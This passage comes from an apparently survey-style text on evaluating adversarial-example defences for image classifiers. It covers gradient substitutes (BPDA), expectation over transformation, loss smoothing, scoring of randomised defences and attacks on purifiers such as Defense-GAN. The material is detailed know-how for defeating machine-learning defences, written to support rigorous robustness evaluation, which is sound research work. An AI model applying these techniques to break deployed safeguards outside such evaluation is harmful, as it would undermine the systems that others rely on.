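The sine and cubic curves are steep where a small change could move the value to another level, and nearly flat where rounding would erase the change. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) attributes a cubic substitute to Shin and Song, and also lists an approach that replaces rounding with random noise as wide as one level.

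These curves can help rebuild JPEG as a differentiable program. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) divides the encoder into five steps: converting the colours, reducing the resolution of the colour information, splitting the image into blocks, applying a cosine transform to each block, and rounding the resulting amplitudes. Only the rounding needs a substitute, because the other steps are easy to differentiate.

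Using the identity as the derivative of the rounding step alone gains little over using it for the whole of JPEG. The encoder transforms a block, divides each amplitude by an entry in a table and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by the same entry and reverses the transform. If the rounding is given a slope of 1, the multiplication cancels the division and the inverse transform cancels the transform, so the derivative of the whole program is the identity, apart from the colour steps and clipping. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses a straight-through estimator for the rounding and describes applying it to adversarial perturbations through JPEG as novel. However, Athalye and colleagues had applied the estimator to JPEG as a whole eight years earlier.

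The sine and cubic curves change the gradient. JPEG would round an amplitude of 0.1 levels to zero. At that amplitude, the identity passes on the full gradient, the sine curve 19% and the cubic 3%, so an attack using either curve spends less of its budget on patterns that compression will remove. However, both curves have zero slope at whole numbers. An image that has already been through the same compression has amplitudes close to whole numbers, so the attack should start from a random point.

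How closely a substitute matches the real component is a poor predictor of how well it will work. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples* compared the cubic with a Fourier series on 1,000 ImageNet images and chose the cubic because its output was closer to real JPEG at every quality setting. But real rounding has no error, and its gradient is still useless. *TAFIM* compared substitutes by the quality of the final result. Using the sine curve in both the forward and backward passes did best, beating the identity, and using real rounding in the forward pass with the sine curve in the backward pass gave comparable results. A close enough substitute can therefore work in both passes, though an evaluator still has to score the attack on the real component.

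### Networks trained to imitate a component

When there is no obvious differentiable formula to approximate the component, the attacker can train a small network to reproduce its output and differentiate through that network. The paper that introduced Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) tested the defence this way. BaRT applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, and some of them have no usable derivative.

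Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and compared the trained networks with other substitutes. They used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps of PGD, and averaged gradients over the defence's randomness. They also built a version of BaRT with only the differentiable transformations, for which exact gradients were available as a reference:

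| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained networks for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained networks did worse than the identity, which needs no training. In the right-hand column, replacing exact gradients with trained networks raised the measured accuracy by 39 points, even though the defence was unchanged.

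Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several causes. The imitating networks had six small convolutional layers, so each output pixel depended only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, but cropping a 224-pixel image can move pixels much farther. The networks were trained on untransformed images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. The gradient also passed through several of these networks in a row, so one bad approximation could make the whole gradient inaccurate. A further problem is that the networks were trained to match the transformations' outputs and not their derivatives, and even a perfect imitation of rounding would have the same zero gradient as rounding.

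Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that BPDA is unreliable for image transformations and recommend that random-transformation defences use only differentiable transformations. Their results are evidence against trained imitators of this design more than against BPDA in general. The best attack on the full defence still used imitators for the few transformations that needed them and exact derivatives for the rest.

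### Testing a substitute

A substitute is good enough if following its gradient raises the loss of the real system. To test this, an evaluator can take a few steps along the substitute's gradient on a batch of images, run each image through the real system before and after, and count how often the loss rises. Steps of the same size in random directions provide a baseline. A single short step can be misleading, because a component such as rounding may return the same output before and after it.

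A finer test compares slopes. If v is the direction that the substitute recommends, the evaluator computes

( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h

on the real system. The distance h has to span several of the component's levels, or the result will usually be zero. A clearly positive average means that the direction is useful at that scale. For a randomised system, both losses have to be averages over many draws.

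The BaRT experiment suggests that the evaluator can also check a substitute by applying the same kind to a component that does have a derivative, then measuring how much weaker the attack is than with the exact gradient. In a pipeline with several substitutes, adding them one at a time shows which ones weaken the attack.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value of an image with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, entry k of the code for a value x is

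τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman et al. (2018) tried to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported raising the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

For the backward computation, Athalye and colleagues replaced this step function with

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

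For a value of 0.68 and ten levels, the two functions give:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold k/l | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Code τ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitute τ̂ | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of τ̂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

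(Athalye and colleagues write that rounding τ̂ down gives τ. Rounding up does, but the slip is harmless because the attack uses τ̂ only for its slopes.)

The attacker feeds the real code to the classifier, obtains a gradient for each of the ten entries, and adds up the gradients for the first six, where the slope is 1. If the sum is positive, the attack raises the pixel value. Steps of 0.008 take it from 0.68 to 0.688, 0.696 and 0.704. The last step crosses 0.7, so the seventh entry becomes 1.

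This substitute is crude because the sum leaves out the seventh entry until the pixel has crossed the threshold, even though that is the only entry the attacker can change for this pixel under a budget of 0.031. After the crossing, the sum includes the seventh entry and can turn negative if the crossing was a mistake, which gives the attack a chance to correct it. Using τ̂ in the forward pass as well would remove this correction and give the classifier fractions such as 0.58, which were absent from its training inputs.

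The original evaluation used Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent, which searches over the encoded values. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, this attack reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training to 50%. BPDA reduced it to 0% at the same budget and 1% at half that budget, so the encoding had added no measurable robustness.

The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, using training examples made with seven steps of their own attack, and claimed 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' attack, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 47% at the same budget. The original results had already contained a warning, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, which meant that an attack without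 access to the defended network did better than the white-box one.

Thermometer encoding made adversarial training worse because it weakened the attack used in training. If that attack misses the worst perturbations, the network learns to resist only the ones the attack finds. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several later defences and advise designers to train against a strong adaptive attack.

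### The low-precision networks in EMPIR

EMPIR, the majority vote of three networks from the section on losses, has one network that computes at full precision. The other two round each neuron's output to 2 bits, and one stores its weights in 4 bits while the other uses 2 bits. An attacker differentiates with respect to the image and leaves the weights fixed, so only the rounded outputs block the gradient.

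Tramèr and colleagues suspected gradient masking, but found that the designers' code already contained a BPDA-style substitute. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5% after 100 steps, with a budget less than a third as large (0.031). The substitute gradient alone therefore did not make the original attack strong. The number of steps and the loss may both have mattered, but the published results do not separate their effects.

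### When the loss jumps

The k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) defence replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The gradient exists and the software computes it correctly, but it is misleading because a tiny change to the image can alter which values are the largest, and the effects multiply from layer to layer. The designers intended this to invalidate the gradient.

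Tramèr and colleagues attacked the strongest published version, which keeps a tenth of the values in each layer, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the margin along a random direction, it repeatedly stayed roughly constant over a tiny distance and then jumped to a new value, many times within a change of 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next one.

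A remedy is to smooth the loss. If η is random noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed loss and its gradient are

L̃(x) = E[ L(x + η) ]

∇L̃(x) = E[ η · ( L(x + η) − L(x − η) ) ] / 2σ²

The second formula uses only values of the loss, so it takes the jumps into account. If the loss has no jumps, the attacker can equally well average the gradients at the noisy points. This fails for a staircase-shaped loss because every step is flat, so the average gradient is zero however many points the attacker samples.

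Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average local gradient from 20,000 random perturbations at each step, with a standard deviation equal to the budget, and took 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack is expensive, at about two million evaluations per image. As with thermometer encoding, the defence had ruined the adversarial training that it was meant to improve. (The paper's text describes estimating gradients from finite differences, but its printed formula averages gradients, so it is not certain which method produced the result.)

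*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) developed smoothing into a general extension of PGD. At each step, the attack samples several noisy copies of the image and averages their gradients. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA's accuracy was 48.2% under 100 steps of ordinary PGD and 30.7% under the smoothed attack. For Anti-Adversaries, which adds a layer in front of the classifier, the corresponding accuracies were 43.6% and 25.9%.

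The 30.7% is far above what Tramèr and colleagues found, and an evaluator who stopped at that result would have credited k-WTA with robustness it probably doesn't have. The two studies may have attacked differently trained networks, and each used its own noise levels and numbers of samples. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that the main part of the error in their estimate of the smoothed loss shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Their proof assumes that the network's output changes at a limited rate, which isn't true of a network with jumps. Averaging gradients also misses the jumps' contribution, which on k-WTA may be most of the information.

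### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can also do without a substitute and treat the whole pipeline as a black box that takes an image and returns scores. The simplest method is finite differences, which measures the loss with one pixel value slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two values. This takes 6,144 evaluations per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Score-based attacks need fewer evaluations because they test random directions or a few pixels at a time. Decision-based attacks use only the system's final answer. They typically start from an image that the system already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the answer stays wrong.

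Tramèr and colleagues argue that gradient attacks are not always stronger than gradient-free ones. For example, rounding an undefended network's logits extremely finely would make every gradient zero, but finite differences over a slightly larger distance would still work. They add that even decision-based attacks can match gradient attacks if run to convergence.

The k-WTA designers had relied on transfer attacks, using adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they were trained from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy under attack of less than about 50%.

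Black-box attacks that query the target can be weak too. When Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked k-WTA with ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores, accuracy was still 70.2%, well above the 48.2% under ordinary PGD. Smoothing lowered accuracy under ZOO only to 64.5%. A failed black-box attack is therefore good evidence of robustness only if its success rate has stopped rising with more queries.

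Some defences target score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the returned scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes methods that alter a system's output so that the loss an attacker measures differs from the true loss, while the decision stays the same. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that biases the attacker's estimated direction, and notes that averaging repeated queries reduces random variation but does not remove a fixed bias. A white-box evaluator can read the scores before the system alters them, or use a decision-based attack, which ignores scores.

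### Defences that claim to withstand BPDA

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, try to defeat BPDA by violating what they call its key assumption, that g(x) ≈ x. Their preprocessor g first applies a version of JPEG compression, then stretches or squeezes random parts of the image, which moves pixels from their original positions. The output g(x) is far from x, but the classifier still has 95% accuracy on images that it got right before.

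They tested the defence with targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images. BPDA with the identity function had a success rate of 2% when it reached the distortion limit. Also averaging over 30 random draws raised this to 7%. Against most earlier preprocessing defences, attacks had succeeded more than 90% of the time within 50 rounds.

This shows that the identity is a bad substitute for a preprocessor designed to be unlike it. BPDA only requires a differentiable function close to g, and a better one is easy to find here. If the distortion moves an object five pixels to the left, the classifier's gradient for that object is also shifted five pixels to the left, and the identity applies it to the wrong input pixels. But for any fixed random draw, each output pixel is a copy or a weighted average of input pixels, so the distortion has an exact derivative that maps the gradient back to the correct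 pixels. The compression is close to the identity, and BPDA has defeated ordinary JPEG many times. Qiu and colleagues did not report an attack that combined the exact derivative of the distortion with the identity for the compression. The corresponding combination was the strongest attack on BaRT.

Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues undermines the claim. They ignored the compression, attacked the distortion and the classifier with averaged gradients, and tested each result on the full defence. This succeeded 40% of the time after 50 rounds and 90% after 7,424. They call the attack impractical because 10,000 rounds took almost 20 hours, and they still state in their summary that the defence keeps the success rate of the strongest attacks below 7%. The white-box threat model does not limit the attacker's time, so their own results refute that figure. Applying the compression three times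 kept the success rate below 50% for 10,000 rounds, but the attack still ignored the compression.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's malware defence, discussed in the section on PGD, should be an easy case for the straight-through estimator. Their formula rounds values between 0 and 255, and at the coarsest setting the levels are 16 apart. If their budget of 0.1 is a share of that range, the attacker can move a feature by 25, which is always enough to reach another level. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi passed gradients straight through the rounding and averaged them over ten random draws of the defence's uncertainty estimate. This attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than plain PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 37.2% of the time.

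They take the similar results as a sign of genuine robustness and describe the BPDA attack as the "strongest adaptive attempt". When an attack uses more knowledge of the defence but succeeds less often, the more likely explanation is that it was badly run, and the cap of 50 queries would explain the result here. The estimator also approximates only the rounding step. The defence chooses the number of bits according to the classifier's uncertainty, and this number changes abruptly at fixed thresholds, so an attacker would need a differentiable substitute for that step too. The result is weak evidence of how BPDA would perform with enough steps.

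The label "BPDA" can also be uninformative. *S2O* (2026) reports improved accuracy "under BPDA", with 20 iterations, for ResNet-18 networks. Its method changes how a network trains and does not appear to add a non-differentiable component. If there is nothing to replace, BPDA is identical to PGD, and the result is an ordinary 20-step PGD evaluation. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can be useful on a differentiable network whose gradients are poor, but the evaluator then has to choose a substitute and say which part of the network it replaces.

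## Defences that use randomness

Some defences crop or shift an image at random, add noise to it, or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. A white-box attacker cannot know the next set of random choices, and so has to find one perturbation that works on choices not yet seen.

### Why one draw misleads the attack

When the system draws random values r, its loss on input x is L(x; r). The gradient of L(x; r) shows how to raise the loss for that draw alone. If a defence shifts each image by a random distance, making one pixel brighter may raise the loss at one shift and lower it at another. An ℓ∞ attack makes this problem worse because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. An entry that is slightly positive on average but varies widely between draws still moves its pixel by a full step, in an almost random direction.

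A defence that adds noise can look strong if the evaluator uses only attacks that make minimal changes and don't account for the noise. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and then added small random noise to the finished adversarial examples. The noise raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84.37% against FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change and so stops just past the decision boundary. Accuracy under PGD stayed at zero. On the strongest adversarially trained network they tested, noise raised accuracy by 12 points under FAB, but only from 66.15% to 66.24% under nine pooled attacks.

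### Expectation over transformation

The standard remedy is to maximise the average loss over the defence's random draws. The method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye introduced it with other co-authors in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues used it against randomised defences the following year. The attacker's objective is

J(x) = E[ L(x; r) ], averaged over r

An expectation is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

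∇J(x) = E[ ∇L(x; r) ]

The attacker estimates this average from m independent draws:

ĝ(x) = (1/m) · Σ ∇L(x; rᵢ), for i = 1 to m

Suppose one gradient entry has mean μ and standard deviation σ across draws. The sum of m independent draws has variance mσ². Dividing the sum by m gives the average and divides the variance by m², leaving σ²/m. The average therefore has standard deviation σ/√m, so halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

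The table applies this to an entry whose noise is five times its mean, assuming that the noise is roughly normal:

| Draws per step | Noise relative to the mean | Steps in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass, so an attack with N steps, m draws per step and r restarts computes N × m × r gradients per image. With 100 steps, 20 draws and 5 restarts, that is 10,000 gradients. The draws within a step can run in parallel if they fit in memory, but the steps must run one after another.

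The derivation assumes that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on x. If they do, the average is only an approximation because it leaves out the effect of x on those probabilities. If the deployed system averages its logits over several draws before it decides, the attack should also average the logits before computing the loss, because averaging the losses from individual draws generally gives a different result.

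### Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning

Two defences from ICLR 2018 show how evaluators went wrong before they used EOT. The first enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size below 331, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at a random position. There are 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these patterns and left accuracy at 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. According to Athalye and colleagues, the designers dismissed an attack over a wider choice of patterns as "computationally impossible" and said that it might not converge.

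EOT takes a fresh random sample at each step, so over many steps the perturbation has to work across the whole distribution, even if the attacker never tries every pattern. The designers' attack could instead overfit its perturbation to the patterns in its fixed set. Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

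Stochastic activation pruning sets some of the neurons in each layer to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on their values, and scales up the rest. Its designers tested it against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one. They also had to fix a numerical fault that made the gradient explode when the defence divided by numbers close to zero. The averaged gradient was not exact, because the pruning probabilities depend on the image, but the attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

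### When one draw per step is enough

EOT may not have been essential to these results. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran several published EOT attacks with only one draw per step. They sometimes changed the number of steps or the step size as well:

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps with one draw | Success |
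|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The noise-based detector from *The Odds are Odd* | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack with one draw per step still averages over the randomness, because each step uses a different draw and the errors partly cancel along the attack's path. Smaller steps make this averaging more effective. The gradient entry in the table above has the right sign 58% of the time. With steps of ε/4, wrong-signed steps keep moving the pixel back from the edge of its range, and it ends up about 0.5ε short on average. With steps of ε/40, the average shortfall is about 0.07ε. Gao and colleagues accordingly used a step size 100 times smaller for random cropping.

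EOT is more useful against defences with more randomness. Gao and colleagues attacked a network that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images with values from 0 to 1. With 1,000 gradients per image, their targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time when it used 100 steps with ten draws per step, and 34.8% when it used 1,000 steps with one draw per step. They advise evaluators to tune a standard attack before adding EOT. Otherwise, a successful EOT attack can give the false impression that the defence withstands simpler attacks.

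Randomness may add little to the robustness of some randomised defences. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) compared three defences with versions that reused the same random values for every input. One defence was about equally robust in both forms, and so was another when it combined about five noisy copies of each image. The third, which cleans images with a diffusion model, kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. This gap could mean that randomness helps the defence, or that the attack handles randomness badly.

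### Mixup Inference

Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-examination, blends each input with other images before classifying it. The stronger version chooses 15 random images with a different predicted label, blends each with the input in a 40:60 ratio, and averages the network's logits over the blends. Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation to 60% of its size. The designers also expected that moving the input towards distant images would disrupt the remaining perturbation.

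They reported 63.4% accuracy against an oblivious attack and about 57% against an adaptive one, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence. For another of their networks, the two attacks gave very similar results, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that the adaptive attack did not suit the defence. The defence paper's main text and appendix described different adaptive attacks, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code, which ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the finished adversarial examples.

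Averaging the finished perturbations from several runs leaves part of the perturbation budget unused when the runs disagree. If 60% of the runs raise a pixel value by ε and 40% lower it by ε, the average raises it by only 0.2ε. An attack that instead averages the gradients at every step can raise the value by the full ε if the average gradient stays positive. The runs may also have found different ways to fool the network, and a mixture of them need not fool it. If noisy gradients made each run fail, averaging the final perturbations can't correct the steps that led to them.

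Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack. At each of 50 steps of 1/255, they drew new images, computed the averaged logits exactly as the defence does, and differentiated through the whole calculation. Accuracy fell to 43.9% at a budget of 8/255, only 1.4 points above that of the network without the defence. They did not add EOT, because the defence's own 15 blends already averaged the gradient. They think more steps or repetitions would probably lower accuracy further, but did not run them because of the computation required.

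### ME-Net

ME-Net combines randomness with a step that has no usable derivative. It randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels, then estimates the missing ones by matrix completion. The network trains on images processed this way, and at test time it classifies a single random reconstruction of each image.

ME-Net's designers evaluated it thoroughly, including with PGD and BPDA, using the identity as the substitute for the whole preprocessor. They ran this attack from several random starting points, but each gradient still came from one random mask, so the restarts did not reduce the noise in the attack's steps. Score-based and decision-based attacks also failed, but both do badly when the system's outputs are random. Two other attacks designed for the defence were much weaker than PGD with BPDA, so neither was a suitable adaptive attack.

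Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' BPDA results with 200 steps and then averaged the BPDA gradient over 40 random masks at each step:

| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255) | BPDA alone | BPDA with 40 averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The stronger attack used 8,000 gradients per image instead of 200, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage came from averaging and how much from extra computation. The result still refutes the original figures. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% accuracy on the same architecture, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. This is probably because the attack used during training was weak, as with thermometer encoding.

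To find out why 15% accuracy remained, Tramèr and colleagues first checked whether the preprocessor was close enough to the identity for the BPDA substitute to make sense. It was not, because the reconstruction step failed to restore the missing pixels and its output was almost the same as the masked image. They therefore used the exact derivative of the mask and kept BPDA only for the reconstruction, but this attack was slightly weaker.

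They then attacked the network without its preprocessor and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network would normally fall to about zero. This network's gradients were also easy for a person to interpret, as earlier work had found for adversarially trained networks. Training on masked images had apparently made the network itself somewhat robust, as its designers had suggested it might. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a better attack on the full defence was unlikely to reduce accuracy far below 15%. They left open whether a stronger attack on the network alone could reduce it below 10%.

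### How many draws are enough

Recent papers differ on how many draws of the defence's randomness an attack needs at each step. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tried 1, 5 and 10 draws in an attack that makes examples on one system for use against others. Five draws did much better than one. Ten added little and took far longer, because memory limits prevented the extra draws from running in parallel. Eustratiadis and colleagues combined up to 32 draws with their method of smoothing the loss, and the attack stopped improving at about 16 draws for each. Even 32 draws of the defence's randomness could not replace the smoothing.

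Other defences need more draws. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, reports PGD results with 5, 10 and 20 draws. Increasing the draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255, but by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 6.34 points between 10 and 20 draws. The attack was still improving, so 20 draws were not enough to establish the defence's robustness at that budget.

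No single number of draws is enough for every defence, because the noise in the averaged gradient depends on the defence, the budget and the image. An evaluator can keep the number of steps and the step size fixed and double the number of draws until accuracy under attack stops falling. Comparing the signs of two independent averages at the same image takes less compute. If the signs match on little more than half of the entries, most of each step is noise.

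The number of steps needs the same check. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.10% accuracy for a randomised defence under 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, with five draws per step and five restarts. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100, which the paper reasonably interprets as a sign of informative gradients. But the attack had not converged, so 76.10% is probably a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

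### Scoring a randomised system

A deterministic system either misclassifies a finished adversarial example or does not. A randomised system gives the right answer with some probability p, and the measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts:

| Probability of a correct answer | Average accuracy | Accuracy if the attack must succeed on all ten draws | Accuracy if one success in ten is enough |
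|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | below 0.1% |

Average accuracy is a suitable measure when the attacker gets one attempt. Athalye and colleagues also used a much stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the model misclassifies the input in all ten of ten runs. They still reduced accuracy to 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for stochastic activation pruning, so lucky draws can't explain the attack's success. A defender should not use this rule to support a claim of robustness, because it would usually count an input as safe even if the model misclassified it 90% of the time.

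An attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly may need only one success. If the system withstands each submission independently with probability p, it withstands all N with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, it withstands 100 submissions only 37% of the time. Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew, even with 100 copies per vote. A version that reused the same noise always gave the same answer to the same input, so repetition did not help the attacker.

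Evaluators can also overstate an attack's success by selecting favourable random draws. Counting an image as broken if any intermediate point succeeds is fair only for a deterministic system. If a randomised system makes an error 2% of the time regardless of the attack, checking it after each of 100 steps would count 87% of images as broken. The same problem arises when the evaluator tries each of several restarts once and keeps any that succeeds. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) avoid this in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* by saving one finished example per image and scoring it on fresh draws.

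Using more scoring draws makes the result more precise. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured accuracies from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% when they combined 50 draws. They consider 50 a practical choice for CIFAR-10, while *Stochastic Security* (2020) needed about 150 for a different defence. Both works treat the defended system as a deterministic classifier that averages over all its possible draws.

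Combining many random draws into one answer is appropriate in an evaluation if the deployed system does the same. If the system answers after one draw, the evaluator should instead average the accuracy of single answers, because combining them tests a different system. Combining draws can raise or lower the measured accuracy. For one defence, Du and colleagues found that using 50 draws instead of one raised accuracy under an ℓ2 attack from 70.0% to 77.7%, but lowered it under an ℓ∞ attack from 43.5% to 41.8%.

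Randomness also causes mistakes on clean inputs, so evaluations should measure robust accuracy over all test inputs, not only those the system classified correctly before the attack. The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* describes a classifier that separates two overlapping groups of numbers. Without a defence, it classifies 84.1% of inputs correctly, and 59.4% of those remain correct under attack. Adding a random shift lowers accuracy before the attack to 71.1% and raises the share that remain correct to 70.4%. Robust accuracy, the product of the two percentages, is 50% in both cases. The apparent gain comes entirely from excluding inputs that the random shift had already caused the classifier to get wrong.

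## Defences that clean the input by a long computation

Purification defences change an image before classifying it. They use a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, or an optimisation loop to find a similar image without the attacker's perturbation. When every operation in this computation has a derivative, an attacker can in principle apply the chain rule to all of it. But the computation may take a hundred steps or more, and evaluators have often left it out of the attack or approximated it.

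### Why length causes trouble

Suppose the purifier turns the input x₀ into x₁, then x₂, and so on up to x_K, which goes to the classifier. If Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives for step k, the chain rule gives

∇L at x₀ = J₁ᵀ · J₂ᵀ · … · J_Kᵀ · ( ∇L at x_K )

An attack that differentiates through the loop in this way treats it as one very deep network. Researchers call this unrolling. The repeated multiplication can make the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps shortens the gradient by 10%, about 0.003% of its length remains, and if each lengthens it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The gradient's overall length doesn't affect an ℓ∞ attack, but the steps rarely scale every part of the gradient equally, and rounding errors can be larger than the parts that shrink most.

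Memory is the other obstacle, because automatic differentiation normally stores every layer's intermediate results at every step until the backward pass uses them. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 steps of one type of purifier into 40 gigabytes of memory, but the defence itself runs for 100 steps.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

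PixelDefend uses a generative model that assigns a probability to any image. Its designers argued that adversarial examples mostly have low probability, so the defence searches for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. They dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical and claimed 46% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack using BPDA, with the identity function's derivative in place of PixelDefend's, and reduced accuracy to 9%. The substitution was reasonable because PixelDefend's output has to stay close to its input. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

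Defense-GAN protects classifiers of handwritten digits. It trains a generator G, which turns a short vector z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then gives G(z) to the classifier. The search runs many steps of gradient descent from several random starting points.

Defense-GAN's designers attacked it by unrolling this search. Although they set no limit on the size of the perturbation, the attack fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. An attacker with no limit could replace the digit with another one, so the low success rates were evidence that the attack was broken.

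Athalye and colleagues avoided the search with a change of variables, also called reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), and chooses a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The long computation drops out, and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the generator itself, because a perfect search would return any image that the generator had produced. The attack minimises

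‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c sets the balance between the two terms. Each gradient passes through G only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Running 50,000 steps took less than a minute per image and always produced an adversarial example. The average distortion was almost one and a half times what an undefended classifier required.

These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect. Given an image that the generator had produced, the search often settled on a slightly different one, which undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy, so Defense-GAN is the defence that they broke only partly. Its principle failed, since the generator can produce adversarial examples, but its flawed implementation still gave some protection.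 Before relying on a change of variables, an evaluator should run the real purifier on some values of h(z) and check that they come back unchanged.

### How diffusion purification works

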